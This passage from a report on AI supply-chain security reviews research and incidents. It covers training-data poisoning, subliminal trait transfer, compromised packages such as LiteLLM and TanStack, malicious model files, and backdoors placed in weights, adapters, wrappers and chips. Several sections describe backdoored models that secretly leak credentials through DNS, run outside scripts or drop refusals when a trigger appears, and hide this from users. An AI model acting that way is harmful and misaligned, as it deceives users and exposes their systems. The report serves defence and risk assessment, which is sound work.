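All of these experiments used models much smaller than frontier models, so 250 documents should not be taken as the number needed to plant a backdoor that makes Claude or GPT write buggy code. Hu and colleagues also leave open whether poisoning can plant behaviour that adapts to each situation, such as inserting a different subtle flaw into each customer's code. Even so, a large quantity of clean data now looks like weak protection, and a vendor that relies on it should have to explain why.

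### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output seems to have nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
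2. They delete any answer that contains anything other than numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal. It sometimes names cats far more often than before.

The lists contain no code that a person could read. The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it picks, and training a student with the same starting weights to imitate those choices can shift its weights in a direction that also favours cats. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), most of the effect comes from a small set of tokens where teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. The effect mostly disappears when researchers hide those tokens from the student.

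In this form the effect is fragile. Teacher and student normally have to share a base model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The student also needed the same standing instructions in testing as in training. In one case, it named wolves in 50.4% of answers with matching instructions and 12.9% with none, compared with a normal rate of 8.9%.

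*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the basic finding but reports that the effect's strength varies with the trait, the task and the model. The Ministral family showed no effect. Nief and colleagues also saw none in Llama 3.1.

Natural language seems to carry traits more readily than numbers do. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models trained on faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, and two of five animal preferences transferred strongly despite heavy filtering. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studies chains of models, each trained on the output of the one before. Traits that reached the first student faded only slowly down the chain.

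*Phantom Transfer* shows that hidden traits can also pass between unrelated models. Draganov and colleagues had Google's Gemma 3 write short answers to everyday questions under instructions to favour Ronald Reagan. They removed every answer with a detectable reference to Reagan or sign of approval, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the rest. When asked about its favourites, GPT-4.1 then named Reagan in about 80% of answers. The method also worked with other targets and when the behaviour was tied to a trigger. Some attacks of this kind therefore don't need a shared base model, so a vendor can't rule out the risk by checking that its data came from a different model family.

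The main datasets were entirely poisoned, though, and the attack's success depended on how much of the data was poisoned. It therefore suits a supplier who delivers a whole dataset, or an intruder who controls the model that generates it, much better than someone who posts on websites.

### How well the defences work

Filters that catch crude poisoning can miss subtler attacks. Draganov and colleagues tested a word-frequency check and an AI judge on a standard backdoor dataset in which an invented word marks the poisoned examples. Both methods caught every poisoned example, but neither caught more than about 5% of the Phantom Transfer examples. When the researchers gave the judge an exact description of the attack and its target, it still caught only 1.4% to 5.8%, depending on the target.

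None of the eleven defences tested stopped the attack consistently. Having another model rewrite every answer helped in some cases. It cut mentions of Reagan by the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini from 78% to 24%, but mentions of the United Kingdom, another target, rose from 36% to 52%.

Results elsewhere vary just as widely. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones, in which most filter set-ups found no poison and the best missed more than half of it. For datasets of images with captions, *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that caught an average of 98.4% of the poison while discarding 5.4% of the clean data. Three older filters caught between 7.4% and 46.9% of the poison in the same datasets. Losing 5% of a huge image collection is probably acceptable, but the result may not carry over to text.

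If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a better filter increases how many the attacker has to publish. For 250 to survive, the attacker has to publish 2,500 if the filter catches 90% of them, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. Publishing more takes more effort and is more likely to be noticed, but an attacker who can post automatically may be able to keep up.

Most filters in a vendor's pipeline weren't built to find poison. The quality filters that Graf and colleagues tested let through 5.5% of their planted comments and 7.2% of genuine ones, so they were removing comment pages in general. Deduplication, which deletes repeated documents, didn't change how many planted comments survived in the same tests. It should work better against someone who posts the same text thousands of times. But Hu and colleagues varied the topic and style of every poisoned document, partly so that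 the model would learn the general rule, and that variety would also defeat deduplication. Rewriting web text with another model before training, which some developers do, removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of false claims.

Pinned hashes prevent a narrower problem, split-view poisoning. The dataset's maintainer records a hash of each item when adding it to the list, and the user rejects any download that doesn't match. The new owner of an expired domain can't produce a different image with the same hash. But users also lose images that a website has resized or saved in another format for harmless reasons. As with model files, a hash doesn't help if the original was already bad, such as a Wikipedia article that an attacker edited just before the snapshot. To counter such edits, Carlini and colleagues recommend copying articles in a random order, or waiting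 long enough for moderators' corrections to reach the copy.

The most obvious defence against a dishonest contractor is to check suppliers. A vendor can vet the firm, record who wrote or edited each item, and have unrelated people rate the same answers so that one rater's odd pattern stands out. These measures make sense, but they have the least evidence behind them of any defence, and there don't seem to be published measurements of how much poisoned data they catch. The vendor can't count on noticing the problem during training either. *SilentCall* reports that training loss, the error measure developers watch, did not indicate which runs would end up with a backdoor.

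A vendor that discovers an attack afterwards is in a better position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker can teach a model a trigger rule through labelled examples alone, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can work out the rule. Those examples can be hard to get, because an attacker who rarely uses the trigger will leave few behind.

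Because no vendor can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them, for instance by running it in an isolated environment or asking a person to approve risky commands. Buyers can do these checks themselves without seeing any training data. The checks would probably stop an agent from downloading and running a stranger's program. They would help much less against a coding model that writes a subtly unsafe database query, because the user asked for the query.

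## Breaking in through software, build systems and contractors

Fine-tuning data, checkpoints and training code are private, unlike public web pages, so to change them an outsider usually needs a stolen password or a malicious program running inside the vendor or one of its suppliers. In the first half of 2026, attackers repeatedly got such programs onto AI companies' machines by corrupting open-source packages that the companies already used.

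Deep chains of dependencies make this easier. A developer who installs one package also gets everything it depends on, often without knowing the names, and the installer usually fetches the newest compatible version. One example is LiteLLM, an open-source package that connects programs to models from many vendors. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, developers install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, and 40% to 50% of those installs take whatever version is newest.

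Automated build systems are another weak point. When developers change their code, a build system tests, packages and publishes it. To do this, it holds credentials such as the passwords and keys for publishing a release. It also runs many outside tools, and if the system doesn't isolate them properly, any one of them can read every key.

Rival vendors also share contractors, so one break-in can expose material from several competitors. Mercor supplies data to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nolan (2026) names Meta as another customer (*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

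PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers put malware into a popular package, collect publishing credentials from the developers who install it, and use those credentials to corrupt more packages.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM to Mercor

The first chain began with Trivy, an open-source tool maintained by Aqua Security that scans software for known security flaws. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first intrusion to late February 2026, when attackers exploited a misconfigured build process and extracted a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the intrusion on 1 March and replaced its credentials. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), a public vulnerability record, the team didn't revoke all the old credentials at once, so for a few days the attackers could have used one that still worked to steal the new ones.

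The attackers struck again on 19 March. At about 17:43 UTC they pointed 76 of the 77 version labels on trivy-action, a component that runs Trivy in automated builds on GitHub, to malicious code. A project that had used the same labelled version for years now ran the attackers' script without having changed anything. The script stole credentials and then ran the genuine scan, so the build seemed to finish normally. The attackers also released a malicious version of Trivy itself.

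Aqua says its team contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC, but it also reports later exposure times. The malicious Trivy release was available for 3 hours and 20 minutes, until 21:42, and trivy-action was exposed for about 12 hours, until the next morning. On 22 March the attackers returned, published two more malicious releases and made some of Aqua's internal code public. Aqua reports no sign that they reached its commercial products, which it builds on separate systems with separate credentials. Aqua adds open-source Trivy code to the commercial version only after a delay and a security review.

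LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their build system to check their code. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives the company's understanding of what went wrong. The build fetched Trivy without specifying a version, and every step shared one environment that held long-lived publishing passwords. As a result, a scanner that only needed to read code could also read the password for releasing LiteLLM to the public.

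On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they bypassed the official release process and never changed the source code on GitHub, so reviewing the public code would not have revealed the malware. The malware searched for cloud keys, database passwords and the tokens that control clusters of machines, then sent what it found to the attackers. In version 1.82.8, it ran every time Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. LiteLLM says the attack did not affect its cloud service or its official container image, which was locked to an earlier version.

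People noticed the attack quickly because the malware had a bug. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recounts that the package reached one of the AI company's machines as an indirect dependency of a coding tool plugin, and that the malware then kept launching copies of itself until the machine crashed.

Published accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available because they give different times for when PyPI quarantined the package, blocking further downloads. LiteLLM, FutureSearch and NHS Digital (2026), which issued a security alert to the English health service, all put the first upload at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, a follow-up based on public download logs, puts the quarantine at 11:25.

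| Account | Time available | Downloads of the malicious versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |
| NHS Digital | About 3 hours | Not given |

PyPI's figures are the ones to use because PyPI imposed the quarantine. The shorter times also don't fit the other evidence. PyPI received its first report of malware at about noon, 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so a quarantine at 11:25 would have come before anyone had reported a problem. FutureSearch also counts 72 minutes from its first symptom to public disclosure. The version that crashed its machine didn't exist until 10:52, which puts disclosure at 12:04 at the earliest. A company checking its own records should include installs made after the quarantine. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package up to 16:00 UTC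 to check, because PyPI didn't finish deleting the files until about then.

FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that listed LiteLLM as a dependency, and 88% of them would have accepted a malicious version. In August, security companies published different figures for the possible damage. Security Arsenal (2026) describes an analysis of about 434,000 files captured by the attackers, with potential exposure at more than 2,100 organisations. Corgea (2026) gives 434,000 build pipelines and more than 2,500 organisations. Files and pipelines aren't interchangeable, because one pipeline can produce many files, and neither set of figures is a count of confirmed break-ins.

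At the start of April, Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it, along with what it called "thousands of companies". The extortion group Lapsus$ said it had Mercor's data. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reports a claim of hundreds of gigabytes, while Nolan reports a claim of up to four terabytes, including source code and database records. Mercor did not confirm either figure. The samples that Lapsus$ published appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

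Mercor (2026) reported on 25 June that its investigation found the breach had affected sensitive information for "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It said the impact on customers' information was also very limited because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. It said no employee data was affected.

Mercor's customers reacted differently to the breach. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), Meta stopped its projects in early April, while OpenAI continued its own and investigated whether its training data had been exposed. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later said it had ended the relationship. This appears to conflict with Mercor's statement in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it,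 unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

Mercor's announcement covers whose information the attackers reached, but not the integrity question of whether anyone changed training material. An intruder with the right password might edit an answer key instead of copying it, and the customer would receive the altered key as a normal delivery. None of these accounts suggests that this happened, but a customer that asks only whether its data was exposed won't learn whether it was altered.

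### From TanStack to OpenAI

The second chain began with TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. Developers get them from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, breaks the attack of 11 May 2026 into three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. One of TanStack's automated checks ran code from such proposals with the main project's permissions, so the attacker's code ran inside the trusted project.
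2. That code planted files in a cache, a shared store that saves builds from downloading the same packages repeatedly.
3. The genuine release process later loaded the planted files. They read a short-lived identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish to npm.

The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The packages still carried valid signed records of their origin (a later section explains why). According to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an outside researcher spotted the attack within 20 to 26 minutes, the maintainers marked the versions as unsafe within the hour, and npm removed the files that evening.

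The TanStack attack got around a defence that would have helped LiteLLM. After March, PyPI and LiteLLM recommended replacing long-lived publishing passwords with tokens that expire quickly, because a thief can still use a long-lived password weeks after stealing it. TanStack had no long-lived password to steal, but the attacker's code was already running in the release process while the token was valid, and the attacker needed only six minutes. Short-lived tokens are still a good idea, but they don't protect a build system with malicious code inside it.

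The malware then spread by itself to more than 170 packages from TanStack and other publishers, and reached two employee devices at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal code repositories that the two employees could use. OpenAI confirmed that the attackers took "limited credential material" from these repositories and says the attack affected no other information or code.

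Those repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on iOS, macOS and Windows. A signing certificate lets a device check that an app came from its stated maker, so a thief could use one to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as real. OpenAI doesn't say whether the certificates were among the credentials the attackers took. It replaced the certificates as a precaution and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June.

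OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. It also saw no misuse of the stolen credentials. OpenAI didn't mention model weights in its statement. Weights are presumably intellectual property, but companies usually mean theft when they say intellectual property was compromised, and it's unclear whether "software" includes weights.

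OpenAI had a similar incident six weeks earlier. On 31 March, an automated process for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a common library for sending web requests. The process had access to a signing certificate. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably failed to steal the certificate, partly because of when it ran. OpenAI blamed its own configuration, which requested a component by a label that could be moved to a different version and set no minimum age for new packages.

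A minimum age makes the installer ignore any version published too recently. PyPI gives three days as an example, which would have kept out both the LiteLLM and TanStack releases. The wait also delays urgent security fixes unless the company exempts them, and it only helps if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime. OpenAI began introducing the control after the Axios incident, but the two devices hit in May didn't have it yet. A vendor can therefore truthfully say it has adopted a control while some of its machines remain unprotected, so the buyer should also ask what share of machines has it.

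### Mistral and PyTorch Lightning

The TanStack malware also produced malicious versions of the packages that customers of the French AI developer Mistral install to call its models. The npm versions appeared at 22:45 UTC on 11 May, according to GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026), and a PyPI version appeared early the next day. Mistral removed them within a few hours (Mistral, 2026). The npm versions didn't work because they referred to a missing file, but the PyPI version stole credentials from Linux machines as soon as a program loaded it. As at LiteLLM, the upload to PyPI bypassed the normal release process. That process already used short-lived tokens, according to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026).

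Mistral traced the incident to one developer's device and reported no impact on its infrastructure. The danger was mainly to buyers, who could lose passwords by installing Mistral's official package even though the model behind it was unchanged.

The compromise of PyTorch Lightning came closer to the weights, because developers use the framework to organise training code, and that code may have permission to write to the weights. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) describes versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, which attackers published on 30 April after taking over the publisher's account. Sonatype reports that the malware collected developers' credentials and used them to publish more infected packages.

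### From a stolen credential to altered weights

In all of these attacks, the attackers were trying to steal credentials. A thief would still have to get past several other barriers to change the model that customers use.

The first is write access. A stolen credential gives an attacker only its owner's permissions, and many employees who can read training data have no need to change it. How much access an attacker needs also depends on the method. Someone who adds a few hundred "ledger build 7" files to a fine-tuning dataset needs permission to write to one storage folder. Someone who replaces a checkpoint needs write access to the checkpoint store and a poisoned model that can pass for the real one, which probably means stealing the weights first. An attacker could also edit the training code, or the rules that decide which model answers a request.

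Requiring a second person to approve each change can stop a thief who has the right password. LiteLLM had no such check on uploads to PyPI, so one password was enough to publish a release. PyPI recommends a setting that makes each release wait for a person's approval. The rule also has to cover automated accounts, because the attackers released the malicious version of Trivy through one.

Approvers can catch only problems in the material they review. At TanStack, the malicious files were in the cache, so someone who carefully read the source code for the release would have had no reason to object. This problem is worse for AI models because nobody can read every example in a large batch of training data as carefully as an engineer can read a 20-line change to a program.

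The altered model then has to pass the vendor's evaluations. These offer little protection against a backdoor, because a poisoned model can score as well as a clean one on standard benchmarks.

Finally, the attacker has to finish before the vendor revokes the credential, though altering a dataset may not take long. Revoking the credential doesn't undo changes the attacker has already made. After a theft, the vendor needs to identify everything the credential could write to and check it for changes, including data it hasn't trained on yet. Even the simpler job of replacing credentials can be hard. Trivy's team replaced its credentials after the February break-in, and the attackers came back twice.

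### Did the barriers hold?

LiteLLM, Mercor, OpenAI and Mistral don't report any change to a model's weights in their posts on these incidents, and they don't report checking the weights either. The latest of these posts is Mercor's, from 25 June 2026.

One reading is that the companies' internal barriers contained the attacks. OpenAI says that the attackers got limited credentials from a limited set of repositories, and that it promptly revoked the credentials and saw no attempt to use them. It also hired an outside forensics firm and checked its published apps for unauthorised changes. Mistral's incident apparently went no further than one device and the packages published from it. Keeping employees' laptops, source code and production systems apart should limit a breach in this way.

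The other reading is that an alteration would have gone unnoticed. The LiteLLM attack was discovered because a machine crashed, and an outside researcher caught the TanStack attack. Both involved public packages, which many outsiders download and inspect. Outsiders don't inspect a private fine-tuning dataset, and a few hundred extra files in it wouldn't crash anything. OpenAI's check of its apps doesn't rule out such an alteration, because a company can compare an app with its own build, but weights have no clean original to compare with. OpenAI also published its findings two days after the TanStack attack, and data altered that week might not affect customers until a model trained on it came out months later.

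A simpler explanation is that these attackers weren't trying to alter weights. Their malware took every kind of credential it could find, including cryptocurrency wallets. Researchers attribute the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks to a group called TeamPCP. Nolan reports that the group has said it wants to work with ransomware and extortion gangs. Attackers who want money quickly have little use for a backdoor that may start working next year. So probably nobody altered a model in these incidents, but mostly because the attackers wanted something else, which makes the incidents a poor test of the barriers.

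An intelligence agency could enter by the same routes with more patience and a different goal. It could steal one credential, make one small change and leave. To rule that out, a vendor would need tamper-proof logs of every change made to its training data, code and checkpoints while the stolen credential was valid, and would have to match each change to a person's approval.

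## Tampering with weights, model files and hardware

An attacker who can write to a finished model's files can edit the weights directly, without poisoning any training data, or change the code, storage or chips used to run the model. Most tampering experiments use open-weight models because researchers can download them, alter them and measure the effects. A vendor's closed model probably isn't much harder to alter once an attacker reaches its files, but reaching them takes a break-in or an insider.

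### Model files that run code

Saving a model means turning the numbers in a computer's memory into a file, which programmers call serialization. Many developers do it with pickle, a standard Python tool. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which the computer follows as it reads the file. The instructions can include ordinary Python code, so opening a stranger's pickle file is as risky as running a stranger's program.

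In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported finding two malicious models of this kind on Hugging Face. Code at the start of each file connected the computer to a fixed internet address and let whoever was at that address control the computer. Hugging Face scans pickle files with a tool called Picklescan, which hadn't flagged either model.

The uploader had compressed the files in an unusual format, which ReversingLabs thinks is probably why the scanner missed them. ReversingLabs also found a flaw in Picklescan, which checked that a file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions. Both files were corrupt just after the malicious code. Picklescan reported an error but no threat for files corrupted this way, whereas a program loading one would run the malicious code before reaching the corrupt part.

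The models probably did little harm, because their odd compression also stopped PyTorch's default loading function from opening them. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of the method. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of hearing about them and changed Picklescan to handle corrupt files. But Picklescan works from a list of dangerous functions, and researchers at another company, Checkmarx, found other functions that could run code but weren't on the list.

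Malicious model files seem to be rare. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the software security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. That is under 0.04%, though the figure doesn't show how many people downloaded the 400 models.

An attacker needs only a Hugging Face account to post a malicious file. The file can attack the computer that loads it without changing the model's answers. API customers are safe from this because they never load the vendor's file. The vendor's engineers may be exposed if they download outside models to compare with their own or to generate training text. The malicious code would then run with the engineer's permissions, as the LiteLLM malware did.

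Safetensors, a newer format, stores a model's numbers as pure data, so loading them doesn't run any code. But developers still have to convert older models to it. According to the Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks*, researchers at HiddenLayer found that an attacker could hijack Hugging Face's conversion service and take over any model a user submitted to it.

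Safetensors also does nothing about harmful behaviour in the weights themselves. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) demonstrated this in *Model-as-a-Trojan* by retraining an 8-billion-parameter open model in about three hours on a single Apple M2 Max chip. The model behaved normally in ordinary chat, but when it had a tool for running commands, it read a secret from its environment in the first turn of the conversation and leaked it through a DNS lookup, the request a computer makes to find an internet address. It then answered the user's question without mentioning what it had done.

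The model ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocked all other internet traffic, but it still leaked the secret in all 20 trials, despite instructions not to. The tool's presence triggers the leak, so the attacker never has to send a trigger. A buyer who tested the model only in a chat window would have seen nothing wrong.

The attack works only if the agent software runs the model's commands without asking anyone and has access to a secret. Haryati and Zychlinski found that limiting DNS lookups to an approved list stopped the leak, and that the blocked requests served as a warning. They also recommend logging lookups and planting fake secrets that would reveal a leak. A buyer can apply all of these controls without knowing anything about the weights.

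### A little extra training

In 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, tested how easily fine-tuning could corrupt an open-weight model. According to Digital Trends, Paxton-Fear started with a harmless change, training a model to switch JavaScript coding conventions even after being told not to. Paxton-Fear then trained in a backdoor. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The process cost under $100 and took about an hour. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

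Ten examples is far fewer than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo, or the roughly 1,000 in *SilentCall*, but the tasks were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Paxton-Fear also controlled the whole training run, whereas someone who poisons a vendor's data controls only some of the examples, and the rest can weaken their effect. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes another attack that took similarly little effort, in which a model inserts a malicious script into web pages it writes after fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip.

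Neither demonstration shows how hard the result would be to detect. Digital Trends gives no success rate for Paxton-Fear's model and doesn't describe a trigger. If a model writes insecure code whenever anyone asks for code, a routine code scan has a good chance of catching it. Catching it would be much harder if only "ledger build 7" triggered the insecure code.

The attacker also has to get somebody to use the altered model. flyingpenguin's blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so it doesn't affect anyone who has set their system to accept only the original. This makes the attack much less alarming for a company that downloads a well-known model from its publisher and checks the hash. But as Haryati and Zychlinski note, developers also download community fine-tunes, compressed versions and merged models. Those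 files are supposed to differ from the original, so a buyer can't detect tampering by comparing their hashes with the original's.

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) found no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. But a lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Banerjee observes of sabotage in general that victims don't like to publicise it and attackers have no reason to.

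### Adapters, neurons and memory

An attacker can also confine the change to a small part of the model, such as the adapter that LoRA fine-tuning adds. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a test of five open-weight models, each given a backdoor through a LoRA adapter. The models behaved normally on every other task in the test, but when the task was to change the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, 100% of their outputs contained a potentially malicious addition.

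When an adapter is a separate file, the original model's hash still matches, so a buyer who checks only the main file will miss any tampering in the adapter. Developers can also merge an adapter into the model by adding its numbers to the original weights. This produces a single ordinary-looking file, and the next user won't know it includes an adapter unless someone kept a record.

Microsoft researchers made a backdoor without any training. Their technique, Lazarus, changes a few neurons that the model rarely uses, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). The altered neurons detect a trigger and force the model to output the attacker's command. In a test reported in TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos changed ten neurons in an 8-billion-parameter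 agent model and asked it to repair a web server. The model worked normally for three turns, then the server returned a routine connection error and the model told the computer to download and run an outside script.

Anthropic's Claude worked out much of the technique on its own, so an attacker may not need to be an expert in neural networks. The attacker does need write access to the weights. Microsoft notes that this could come from a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, which puts a company's internally developed models at risk as well as downloaded ones. Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

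Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with the model it supposedly came from. Legitimate fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while Lazarus changes a few by a large amount. Microsoft found that AI agents could spot these edits. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Exabeam security chief Kevin Kirkwood objects that Microsoft gave no detection or false-positive rates and that a real attacker would design around the scanner. Checking for a few large changes might also miss backdoors like AISLE's, which come from fine-tuning and may look like any other fine-tune.

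Some recent models contain a large lookup table of learned values, which gives attackers another component to target. Short sequences of words in the input select entries from the table, and a gate controls how strongly the result affects the model's next step. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen et al., 2026) tested whether an attacker could hide a backdoor in this memory system without changing any other weights.

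The researchers first tested a model with 14.2 million parameters that chose between five tools. With the trigger present, it made the attacker's choice 96.6% of the time. Without the trigger, the rate was 0.1%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 99.6%. When the researchers restored the clean memory values or closed the gates, the attack succeeded at most 0.32% of the time, which confirms that the backdoor worked through the memory.

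The larger test used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-parameter open-weight model released in August 2026. The researchers tried to make the model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. They changed 32.8 million parameters (0.019%), all of which control how the model processes values from the table, and left the table itself unchanged. They trained a separate altered copy for each of two standard sets of harmful requests.

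| Test set | Altered model, no trigger | Altered model, with trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench (115 requests) | 0.9% | 47.8% |
| AdvBench (50 requests) | 0.0% | 64.0% |

The altered model also did almost as well as the original on ordinary questions, answering 84% of 100 factual questions correctly against 87%. A backdoor that works about half the time is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Other uses would be more worrying than removing refusals, which anyone who downloads an open model can already do. The paper matters more as evidence that a very small, specialised part of a large model can hold a backdoor. It doesn't show that the same part could hold a complicated one, such as one that inserts subtle bugs into a customer's code.

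A hash of the complete Qwen model would expose the change, because the memory weights are in the same set of files as everything else. Some designs let developers distribute the memory separately, and a check of only the main weights would then miss the change. A check of the lookup table alone would also have missed it in the Qwen test. Fogel and colleagues built a tool that compares all of these files with a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the clean model and rejected the altered one, but like any hash check, it can't detect a model that was malicious before signing.

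### Unaltered weights in altered code

The software around a model can change its answers too. A wrapper is code that turns a user's question into a prompt and tidies up the answer, and a separate settings file often tells the wrapper how to behave. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, put half of a trigger in the wrapper and half in the settings file. If the wrapper finds that both halves match, it changes the model's answer before the user sees it. Otherwise it passes the answer on unchanged.

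The researchers tested the attack on fifteen deployments of open and closed models, including some that handle images. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only a way to get the altered files to a developer, such as posting them in a public code repository. Checking the model's hash doesn't detect the attack, because the weights haven't changed. When the whole trigger was in either the wrapper or the settings file, an inspector could find it by reading that file, but when it was split between them, the inspector had to consider the two files together.

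This attack is less alarming than a backdoor in the weights. The wrapper is ordinary software, and a programmer who reads it carefully can ask why a formatting script checks cryptographic codes before returning an answer. Somebody must also supply a secret key on the machine running the wrapper, so the attacker probably needs some influence over that machine as well. Arif and colleagues demonstrated simple changes, such as adding text to an answer. Altering answers subtly to suit each question would take a more elaborate wrapper, which might be easier to notice.

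Still, the experiment is relevant to buyers who think of a closed model as a single product. A company that calls a vendor's API through a free wrapper can receive altered answers even if the vendor's security is perfect. The same can happen to a company that buys a chatbot from a software firm, which owns the wrapper.

### Replaced containers

An attacker needs write access to a container registry to replace an image stored there and the model inside it. Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 registries exposed on the public internet, double the number in 2023. About 70% of them, or roughly 5,600, allowed outsiders to upload as well as download. The registries contained 1,453 AI models.

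PromptRiskDB's *AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack*, a copy of MITRE's case study, reports that the researchers downloaded over 20,000 images without a password. The models in them did jobs such as recognising faces, identity documents and objects, and about half were in ONNX, a common format for moving models between systems. An attacker could alter one of these models and upload it under the original name and version label.

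Trend Micro describes the case as based on a real-world attack, but MITRE's record classes it as an exercise. The open registries were real, but the altered model was a hypothetical example of what an attacker could do next. Neither account identifies a frontier vendor among the registries' owners. The count is best read as evidence of how often companies leave registries open.

A check of the image's name and version would still pass after the swap, but servers that request the image by its hash would reject the replacement.

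### A backdoor split between model and chip

An inspector with the right file could in principle detect all the attacks described so far. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that leaves the model almost unchanged. The attack alters at most three neurons in an image classifier so that they give unusually high values when a picture contains a small square pattern. On an ordinary chip, this has almost no effect, and the model still classifies the picture correctly. On a malicious chip, one small circuit detects the high values and another changes the model's final scores so that the model gives the attacker's answer.

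The table shows how often networks assigned pictures with the pattern to the attacker's chosen category. A range means the researchers tested two kinds of network.

| Pictures | Ordinary chip | Malicious chip, one neuron | Malicious chip, three neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.0–0.2% | 100% | 96.8–97.0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.5–0.6% | 100% | 93.6–96.0% |
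| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 0.1% | 100% | 93.0–97.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning didn't remove the backdoor. The one-neuron version still succeeded every time, and the three-neuron version's success rate stayed at about 90% or higher.

Two well-known tools for detecting backdoored models missed HAMLOCK completely, but they also missed the conventional backdoor that the researchers used for comparison, so that result alone isn't very informative. Two other tools, which check individual images with full access to the model, provide a better test. They caught 81% to 100% of the images that triggered the conventional backdoor but did no better than chance on HAMLOCK. Two more tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, were little use against either attack.

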